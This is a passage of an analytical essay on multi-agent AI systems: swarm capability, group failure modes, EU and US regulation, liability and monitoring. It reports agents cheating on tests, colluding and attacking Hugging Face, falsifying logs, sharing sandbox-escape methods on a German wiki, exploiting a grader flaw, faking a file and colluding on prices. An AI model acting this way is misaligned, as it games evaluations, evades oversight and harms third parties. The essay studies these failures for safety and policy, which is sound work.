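The best objection to Naam's argument is that the example leaves out cooperation. Its copies all start from the beginning and ignore one another, whereas real agents could divide a hard problem into smaller ones and build on each other's progress. Naam allows for this when he says the outcome may depend on the structure of the problems, and he admits there is less experimental data than he would like. He extrapolated his curves for a billion agents from much smaller experiments, so they are a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of an explosion in ability but don't establish where the limit is. Noah Smith, who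 published the essay on his blog, adds that the question may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

The most striking possible counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, the unsolved question of whether the equations that describe how fluids move always have smooth solutions in three dimensions or can break down. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, recounts OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that an internal model had found a solution. Smith writes that people widely attribute the result to a swarm of agents, reportedly about 10,000.

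Other mathematicians have to check the announced proof before the question is settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for this problem, won't consider an award until at least two years after publication. For now, the solution is best treated as a serious claim by a company that benefits if people believe it.

If the proof is correct, it would show that AI can go well beyond the routine execution tested by MAKER. We still wouldn't know how much the swarm contributed. The model was new and unreleased, and one copy with enough time might have found the same proof. To find out, OpenAI would have to give one copy, or a few, as much total computation as the swarm used and compare the results. If the small group failed after repeated attempts and the swarm succeeded, that would count strongly against Naam's view. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well,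 because agents can often check a partial result before others rely on it. Success there wouldn't necessarily carry over to work in which mistakes are harder to detect.

### Teams of different models

Patchwork AGI depends on parts that can do different things, but most experiments so far have used copies of the same model. MAKER used one small model throughout, and each team that Wu and colleagues tested also used a single model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different scaffold and no second model. A new team usually comes with a new scaffold too, and the scaffold alone might account for an improvement of that size.

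Kim and colleagues ran a small test of mixed teams, with 13 combinations of models on the web search tasks. When an orchestrator and its agents ran on different models, the team scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than a team using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, and the researchers attributed most of that gain to the stronger member.

These results don't favour mixing models, but they hardly test the idea behind it. Twelve of the 13 teams combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, such as GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, so the weaker model had little to offer that the stronger one lacked. Only one team combined models from different companies, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro directing agents that ran on GPT-5, and it did worst, at 17%. A single poor result could have many causes, including instructions that suited neither model,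 since the researchers didn't adjust them for particular models.

The paper also gives two different baselines for one of its mixed teams, a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones, which scored 42%. A caption reports a large gain over the 32% scored by a team of only the stronger model, while a table reports a slight loss against a baseline of 43%. Until somebody explains the difference, this result shouldn't count as evidence that mixing models helps or hurts.

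Combined systems have also set records on difficult tests. In February 2026, a system built by Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. In May, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Single models soon overtook both. The FrontierMath comparison is slightly unfair because its publisher, Epoch AI, corrected the problems in June, so later models faced a different set.

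These records fit the argument that combining systems makes an ability available sooner, before single models acquire it. They don't show how long the lead usually lasts, because developers announce the combinations that broke a record and seldom the ones that didn't. They also don't show that the systems succeeded because their parts were different. A system can beat every single model available that month because its members have different strengths, or because it makes many more attempts and chooses well among them. Replacing all the members with copies of the strongest one, while keeping the scaffold and budget the same, would separate these explanations.

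The same swap would be a good test of patchwork AGI if the members had different skills, for instance if one model were trained on chemistry, another on law and a third to keep long-term records. The tasks would have to require several of these skills at once, and the best single general-purpose model would need the same tools and budget as the group. None of the experiments described here ran such a test. They give good evidence that copies of a model can make work faster and more reliable, and in some cases more successful, but almost no evidence about whether combining different systems makes the whole more general.

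## Why a combination can be unsafe when its parts are not

A combined system can cause harm without becoming more general. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn, as Bariach and Law do, that agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. The analysis, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists *risk factors*, meaning conditions that make a failure more likely but aren't failures themselves. One risk factor is running several agents on the same model, because they then share its mistakes.

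The list helps explain how acceptable agents can together produce an unacceptable result, but it doesn't estimate how often things go wrong. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents yet. Such a result can come about in at least four ways.

### Harmless abilities that add up

Suppose a company's payroll agent will give the average salary of any team but never one person's pay. Another agent keeps the staff directory and will tell any employee which people have left a team. The payroll agent reports that a team of five earns £40,000 on average and, a month later, that the remaining four earn £38,000 on average. The directory shows who left. The team's total pay fell from £200,000 to £152,000, so if nobody else's pay changed, that person earned £48,000. A third agent that can query both can therefore work out a salary that the payroll agent's rules were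 meant to keep private, even though neither agent broke its rules.

Permissions can add up in the same way. An agent that drafts letters to suppliers can't move money, and whoever approved it probably considered only what it could do by itself. But it can send a request to the payments agent, and if the payments agent treats that request as already approved, the drafting agent can in effect spend money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Reid and colleagues list delegation between agents as the risk factor behind it. They consider language models especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

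### Errors and habits that spread

When an agent works alone, its mistakes usually stay in its own output. In a group, another agent can take a mistake for a fact and build on it. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, the project in which agents share a group chat and a goal. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file named to look like a copy of the list instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

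A common remedy for shared mistakes is to use models from different companies, but the AI Village already did that. Models from different companies may also make many of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, two models that both fail on the same 50 questions will give the same wrong answer to about 30 of them, and a system that treats agreement as confirmation will accept all 30. Discussion between models can make this worse, because they tend to move towards the apparent majority view.

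Someone can also spread bad behaviour on purpose by planting instructions where agents will read them. One assessment of Moltbook counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours, though most may have failed.

### Collusion and conflict

Some harmful behaviour needs at least two participants. Suppose two shops, each with an AI agent that sets its prices, sell the same item, which costs each of them £10. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. At £15, each shop makes £250 a day. If one cuts its price to £14, it makes £400 that day, but the other shop's agent matches the cut overnight and each shop then makes £200 a day. The first shop makes an extra £150 once and £50 less every day afterwards, so from the fifth day it is worse off overall. An agent told only to maximise its own shop's profit can learn this from experience and keep the price high. Customers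 then pay more, as they would under an illegal price agreement, although the agents never exchanged a message.

Simpler pricing software has probably already raised profit margins through interaction between competitors' systems. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. Agents based on language models have so far done the same in simulations. Testing one shop's agent alone would not reveal the problem, because there would be no competitor whose prices it could match.

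Groups can also fail because their members don't cooperate enough. Suppose ten agents share an allowance of 1,000 database searches a day, and each tries to use 150 because more searches improve its own work. Each agent acts reasonably given its instructions, but the allowance runs out two-thirds of the way through the day and all ten stop, including any that could have managed with 50.

### Responsibility that nobody holds

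Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a flight to Sydney and a hotel. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The mistake is not clearly any one party's fault, because the contractor could have given more detail, the chatbot could have asked for it, the booking agent could have checked, and the designers could have required a form with every field filled in.

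Better records solve only part of this problem. They help when nobody knows what happened or when the decisive step is buried in a long chain of messages, but not when no single step was decisive and the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and say that only the whole set of agents can then count as the cause. Naming a human supervisor may not help much either, since agents can work faster than a person can check and the person starts approving by reflex. When the agents belong to different companies, the records are also split, because each company logs only its own side. These problems make the fault hard to fix, whatever the law decides about liability.

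### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to have no contact with the others and to work in its own sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. The test makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the specified way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

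In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what followed. They found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and that some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for information about how ExploitGym was scored.

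The group organised itself quickly. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed conventions for claiming shared work, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, but these worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

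Working as a group gave the agents abilities that none had alone. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own result and would produce information only after they had shut down. A lone agent would gain nothing from such an experiment, but the other agents in the group could read the findings. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, though they say this is hard to judge without more experiments.

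A mistaken belief shared by the agents drove much of their activity. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, and they spent most of the following days trying to defeat that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The group reinforced the false belief and never corrected it, and hundreds of agents helped to attack another company as a result.

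More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The case is an imperfect example of safe parts forming an unsafe whole, because agents were trying to cheat before they made contact, and about 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Acting as a group made the agents' existing tendencies far more dangerous.

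The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six days and took place on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The message counts are probably more reliable than the stories about individual agents.

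### The message board on a German wiki

An earlier group of agents became known only because outsiders investigated. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reported that researchers, including the head of the non-profit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so nobody can tell from the names how many agents there were.

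*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reports that the researchers think the agents had been asked to look up information on the web. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways round their restrictions. An agent could then submit an answer that others had found, so scoring the agents one at a time would partly have measured the group's performance.

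In June, the site's moderator began deleting the pages. One agent noticed that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and posted the name of a backup page, beginning with three Zs, in case the current one was deleted. The moderator could remove pages but couldn't stop the agents. OpenAI could, but it wasn't watching the site. The researchers say that activity dropped sharply a day after the company found out.

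The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents was initially circumstantial. About half the agents used names that suggested a connection, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. Clark notes that OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", but the case is much less well documented than the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers worked mainly from public posts, which can't show what instructions the agents had or how many agents with the same task never used the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that outside researchers had found more affected sites.

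### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could talk to one another through a public bulletin board and direct messages, and could study every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and receive no credit.

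In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader and used it to get an invalid proof accepted, which went into the library like any other. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted invalid proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of what the agents did:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw readily | 9% |
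| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

The agents that hesitated had seen false proofs accepted, which made the warning look like a bluff. They were also losing, because solved problems left the pool and a cheat could claim a problem while another agent was halfway through an honest proof. Reid and colleagues call this kind of risk factor *adaptation pressure*, which arises when repeated competition rewards whichever strategy gains most, whether or not anybody approves of it.

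The objectors warned other agents, filed bug reports and posted public complaints, and one stopped work in protest. This made no difference, because they could not stop the cheating and nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel. Fourteen cheating agents were enough to spoil the work of a hundred, even though more agents than that objected.

This case fits the idea of an unsafe whole better than the attack on Hugging Face does, since 86 of the agents did nothing wrong. It also shows why testing one agent may not be enough. Suppose any one agent has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. A test of a single agent will then miss it 99 times out of 100. In a group of 100 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

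1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With a shared library, one agent's discovery makes the flaw available to all the others. The 1% is only an illustration. The percentages in the table are also illustrative to some extent, because they come from one run that the researchers hadn't designed as a test of cheating, with no comparison group working without a library or without competition. Another hundred agents might behave quite differently.

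### Are many visible parts easier to govern?

These incidents seem to count against one of the more hopeful ideas about combined systems. Drexler argued that services with limited tasks, limited resources and communication that people can inspect should be easier to control than one powerful agent with its own long-term plans. Tomašev and colleagues worry about networks but see a similar advantage. On this view, combining systems makes some of the thinking visible, because people can record the messages between agents, limit who may send them and set rules for the exchange, whereas nobody can yet read a large model's internal computation reliably.

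The incidents partly support them. Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, and could follow an idea from its first appearance to its use by hundreds of agents. Outsiders discovered the group by reading the wiki posts, without help from OpenAI. At DeepMind, anyone could inspect the accepted proofs, and the objectors explained in plain language what was wrong. If one model had reached the same bad decisions internally, investigators would have had much less evidence to examine.

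But someone has to read the messages in time. The wiki was public for weeks before the researchers found the posts, and DeepMind's agents used up the remaining problems in less than half an hour. The volume is also a problem. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on their analysis and still had to trust an unreliable AI to do most of the reading. The logs can also be inaccurate, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had made the log show something other than what it did. The examples they found were small tests, but an inspector who relies on logs has to know that agents can't alter them.

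The incidents don't refute Drexler, because these agents were very different from the services he described. They were general-purpose, some could run for days, and the limits on them failed. But the incidents do show that limits need active enforcement. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal software that agents had been using to leave messages, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests the next day, and within about a day agents were exchanging messages again.

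Drexler also thought collusion would be difficult among systems with different knowledge and different roles. The incidents hardly test this, because all of DeepMind's agents and nearly all of those in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model. That may also explain why they understood one another's terse messages so easily. Agents from several companies might find it harder to collude, though the AI Village's imaginary contact list suggests they can still mislead one another.

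The objectors at DeepMind are probably the best evidence for the hopeful view, since they show that a group can contain members that notice and report wrongdoing. A person who read the first complaints and had the power to pause the run could have saved many of the remaining problems. This safeguard would need few resources, but it isn't dependable. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than nine in ten of the established agents joined in.

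In all three incidents, the agents came from a single developer. The incidents are therefore evidence that groups of agents can coordinate in ways nobody planned, but not evidence about whether AGI could arise from narrow parts. These systems were also easier to govern than many future networks would be, because one company held most of the records and could shut the agents down. The hopeful view is most convincing for a system like that, provided the developer controls every channel and watches each one closely. It is much weaker for an unplanned network across many companies, where the messages may still be readable but no one has access to them all.

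## How the law treats a system built from several models

When agents from several companies cause harm together, the law must establish what to regulate and who is responsible. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them, and neither set fits a combined system well.

### One set of rules for models, another for systems

Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the agent. The developer of a general-purpose model has duties regardless of what people use the model for. The duties of the agent's provider depend mainly on the agent's purpose. If the agent screens job applications, the Act classes it as high-risk, and the provider must manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. If an agent of the same design summarises meeting notes, the provider must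 do little more than tell people they are dealing with AI.

The law will usually classify a combination of models as a system, so the duties that apply to it depend on its use rather than its ability. A network that came close to AGI but was used only to summarise research could be subject to lighter system-level duties than a simple program that ranks job applicants.

The rules for models depend indirectly on ability. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess does not count as general-purpose, however much computation its training used. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright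 policy and publish a summary of the training content.

A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists loss of control over the model as one of these risks.

A model belongs in the stricter tier if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act adds a compute threshold, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced,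 but it can't rely on added safeguards to make its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules, considers that a model's autonomy and use of tools could be decisive.

### Two models that are each below the threshold

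Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A standard estimate in the guidelines is six operations per parameter per token, so training each model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of the threshold. Training both took 1.2 × 10²⁵, or 20% more than the threshold. Whether the law adds the two figures depends on how the models are joined.

| How the models are joined | Operations counted | Above the threshold? |
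|---|---|---|
| Someone merges their parameters into one model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| One model trains on a trillion tokens of unpublished text written by the other | about 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The models stay separate and exchange messages | 6 × 10²⁴ each | No |

Two models with the same structure can be merged simply by averaging their parameters. When models are merged, the guidelines count the computation used to train both. In the second case, where one model is trained on text written by another, writing the text takes about 2 × 10²³ operations and training on it takes another 6 × 10²³. The guidelines count both of these, but not the computation used to train the model that wrote the text.

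Patchwork AGI would combine models as in the third case. Nobody has created a new model, so there is no total to compare with the threshold. The guidelines say that developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but that rule is about what goes into making one model. Applying it here on the grounds that each model benefits from the other's training would extend it well beyond that.

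These results are odd from a safety point of view. Two separate models that divide up work may achieve more than a single model made by averaging them, which may be barely better than either. The developer of the merged model might also persuade the Commission to remove it from the stricter tier, since the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models of the day. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a model reported at 1.2 × 10²⁵ might actually be below 10²⁵.

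Suppose a third firm, the integrator, connects the two models so that they exchange messages, and sells the result as a research assistant. Each developer has the ordinary duties for its own model, including providing documentation that the integrator can use. The integrator provides the system, so it must tell people they are dealing with AI, and it takes on the high-risk duties if it offers the assistant for a purpose such as hiring. Unless the use is high-risk, these rules don't require anyone to assess whether the pair could do dangerous things that neither model can do alone.

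The Commission could still designate one of the models, but only if it found that the model's own capabilities or impact justified the designation. It is unclear how far the Commission could count what the model does in combination with another company's model.

If the integrator merges the parameters instead, it may become the provider of a new model. This depends on whether it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, which here means more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Averaging two finished models takes almost no computation, so the integrator is far below this threshold unless the second model's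 training counts as part of the change, which would put it at three times the threshold. The rule on merged parameters supports counting that training, and the integrator would then have all the systemic-risk duties for a model it never trained. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The guidelines treat tools as evidence of what one model can do. For example, a developer that contests its classification should describe the tool use it expects. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways for developers to meet their duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office says the code's measures on systemic risk already take account of agents. But those measures are for developers in the stricter tier, and neither developer in the example is in it.

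The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. In April 2026, before the Commission could fine these developers, Nannini and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under any part of the Act.

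According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So even if the integrator sold its assistant for hiring, the duties that apply to the combined system would not take effect for more than a year.

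### The same example under American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also base their thresholds on training compute, but set them at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Even the merged model used only 12% of that, so neither law would treat anyone in the example as the developer of a frontier model. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, the result depends on where the law sets the threshold and whether it adds up the training of separate models. If the threshold is also 10²⁶, the result is the same there.

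Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each are a harder case for these laws. Both would already be in the EU's stricter tier, but under the California and New York laws each would be below the threshold while their combined training would be above it. California's definition counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other material changes, which suits one model that its developer keeps improving, but not two finished models that exchange messages. If someone merged the two, it would be debatable whether the training of both counted. California also limits its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties wouldn't apply to a small integrator in any case.

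Both laws define catastrophic risk by its outcome. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A covered developer might therefore have to consider catastrophes that its model could cause in combination with other models. But California counts property damage only if it comes from a single incident, so small amounts of damage that a network of models caused across a million transactions would probably not count.

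### Gaps in the rules for systems and for use

Nannini and colleagues find that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but leaves much about combined systems unsettled. Every provider of a high-risk system must assess that system's risks, but no EU instrument sets out how to combine those assessments when one company's agent passes work to another's. There is also no official list of how risks arise in such chains, for example when errors spread or when individually safe parts become unsafe together. As of April 2026, the AI Office described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

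Companies that supply tools to agents fall almost entirely outside the Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, which is possible only if they know who the suppliers are. An agent that looks for tools while it works may choose one from a company its provider has never heard of. Testing every sequence of tools in advance isn't realistic either, because an agent with 10 tools and a six-step task can use them in a million different sequences.

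For high-risk uses, the Act may be stricter than these gaps suggest. Nannini and colleagues argue that a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU whose behaviour changes over time in ways the company can't trace. If they are right, the law already excludes many unpredictable combinations from hiring or medicine. But it does so only for listed uses, and only when there is a company to hold to the requirement. An unplanned network has many providers, and none of them provides the whole network.

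*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticises compute thresholds because they leave out what happens after training. A developer can improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or giving it a better scaffold. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in a design that uses more computation when it answers. The hundredfold difference is hypothetical, but GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses show that the effect can be large.

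The problem is more serious for groups of agents. A thousand copies of a model have the same training compute as one copy, so a training-compute threshold applies equally to a lone agent and to a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Ansari overstates the problem in saying that existing rules don't cover use. In the EU, a developer whose model is in the stricter tier must keep assessing its risks for as long as the model is in use, and the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when designating it for that tier. The gap is mainly in deciding which models enter the tier, because the automatic test is based only on training.

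### Why a crude threshold is still useful

Compute thresholds have practical advantages that are hard to replace. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can estimate training compute before they build a model. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the computers, can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also rises with cost, so the extra duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

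Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning when they answer, but they think other measures are worse overall. They recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Ansari also thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen, though not as a complete system of regulation.

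As a first filter, a threshold may catch more of the dangerous combinations than the two-model example suggests. The success of a team of models depends heavily on how good its best model is, and most agents on sale run on models from three large developers. If those models are in the stricter tier, many of the strongest combinations already contain at least one model whose developer must assess systemic risk.

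But the filter could become less effective if regulators keep raising the threshold so that it covers only the top 10 to 20 models, because increasingly capable models, and combinations of them, would fall below it. Adding up the training compute of every model in a system wouldn't solve this. It would catch a company that uses two large models for unrelated jobs, and it would still miss a thousand copies of one model. A simple filter can help regulators decide where to look first, but they need to test a combination to find out what it can do.

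### When several suppliers contribute to one harm

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays when harm occurs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Nannini and colleagues say that failure to meet the AI Act's requirements would be strong evidence of a defect.

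Suppose one company's agent controls a home's heating, using weather forecasts from a second company's agent and electricity prices from a third's. The forecast is right for the region but not for the cold valley where the house stands. Electricity is expensive that night, so the heating agent turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, and repairs cost €30,000.

If one company sold the whole system as a single product, the owner can claim from that company because the product as a whole was unsafe, even if each part did what its maker promised. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the owner can claim the full €30,000 from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. This protects the owner if one of them is bankrupt or hard to sue.

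The owner is in a weaker position if she connected three separate products herself. Nobody sold the combination, so she must show that at least one of the three was defective. The Directive helps her by requiring courts to consider the effect of other products that a maker could expect people to use with its own. A heating agent that accepts any forecast without checking for frost in the house might well be defective on that basis.

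If AI agents find one another while working and each behaves reasonably, there may be no defective product to blame for the harm. This is the diffuse causation that Reid and colleagues describe. Joint liability doesn't solve the problem, because it divides responsibility among companies already liable.

The Directive is also limited to injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, and the loss of personal or household data. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that uses out-of-date information and costs its client a lot of money. That example doesn't seem to fit, since the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The client would probably have to rely on a contract or on national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in October 2025, leaving such claims to 27 national legal systems.

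### Treating agents like a firm, and insuring them

Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law to deal with harm that no single agent caused. When a company's employees cause harm together, the victim can sue the company without working out what each employee did. A law could treat a group of agents as a single legal entity in the same way.

Comparing a group of agents to a company is useful, but a company has an entry in a public register, assets, and directors whom a court can order to stop. A group of agents has none of these unless the law requires them, and its members can be copied, replaced or deleted halfway through a job. The companies behind the agents could also use the group to avoid liability. If only the group is liable and it owns nothing, the homeowner will have to pay for her own pipes even if she wins her case. A law of this kind would have to keep those companies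 liable as well, or require the group to hold enough money or insurance to cover claims.

Tomašev and colleagues favour insurance both to compensate victims and to encourage safer behaviour. Suppose a group of agents has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of damage. A premium that just covers the expected loss would be €100,000 a year. If better controls, such as a reliable way to halt the group, cut the chance to 0.25%, the premium would fall to €25,000, saving the operator €75,000 a year. Insurers could also refuse to cover groups without such controls, which would keep those groups out of any market where insurance is compulsory.

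Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 such groups at the higher premium collects €100 million a year and expects about ten claims, worth €100 million in total. But if all 1,000 groups run on the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, the claims come to €10 billion, equal to a hundred years of premiums.

Insurers also need risks to stay stable long enough to price, but agents' behaviour can change faster than that. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are already limiting their coverage with broad exclusions for AI, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. Insurance is therefore promising for burst pipes and similar losses from a known group of agents, but poorly suited to a catastrophe, because the insurer might be unable to pay and no payment would undo the harm.

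## Monitoring the capabilities of combined systems

An insurer can charge a lower premium for a safer group of agents only if somebody can measure what the group can do. Regulators have the same problem, because training compute reveals little about what several models can do together. Evaluators could measure capabilities at three levels: a single model with the best available scaffold, a known combination before its release, and a live network that nobody assembled as a whole.

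### From one model to a live network

Even tests of a single model should include a good scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the scaffold can matter, so a tester should try several, record which one did best and test again when a better one appears. The result is still only a lower limit on what the model can do because, as Reid and colleagues point out, one example is enough to prove that an ability exists, but no practical amount of testing can rule it out. Single-model tests are also needed as a baseline for judging whether a combination can do more than its best member alone.

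For a known combination, the tester assembles all the agents as they will run after release and lets them interact over many rounds in a sandbox. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited range of actions, then adding more. They also suggest causing faults on purpose, such as delaying a reply or corrupting an intermediate result. In the financial report example, a tester could change one revenue figure as it passes from Agent C to Agent D and see whether the error reaches the final summary. To find out whether the group is more general than its members, the tester would compare the group with its best member on many kinds of task, giving both the same tools and budget.

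When the agents belong to several companies, no single company can put all of them in its sandbox. The companies can test together, or one can build stand-ins for its partners' agents, but the stand-ins are only as accurate as its guesses about how those agents work. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other booking agents and, six months later, competes with dozens of them for the same slots.

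A live network has no release date and no fixed membership, so nobody can test it as a whole before it is in use. Anyone monitoring it has to infer its abilities from what its member systems do.

### Signs of growing ability in a network

Tomašev and colleagues propose three indicators for a live network, including the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete. For example, in January the best group and the best single agent might both be able to finish tasks that take a skilled person four hours. By June, the single agent might manage eight-hour tasks and the group sixteen-hour tasks. One of the group's two doublings could come from better models, and the other is a new lead over the best single agent. Without the single agent's figures, a monitor couldn't separate the two.

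*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) compared collaboration between agents with the performance of a single agent, using real activity on Moltbook. It searched 60,045 technical discussions and found 164 cases of collaboration. About 11 of these (6.7%) counted as successful, and the collaborations did significantly worse overall than a single agent.

Another indicator is the share of new groupings that can do something none of their members could do alone. Suppose 1,000 new groupings form in a month and five of them gain such an ability. If 10,000 form in a later month and 50 gain one, the share is still 0.5%, so the network has grown without getting better at combining skills. If 400 of the 10,000 gained one, the share would be 4%, which would be a reason to investigate. This is probably the hardest indicator to measure, because someone has to know what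 every member could do before it joined.

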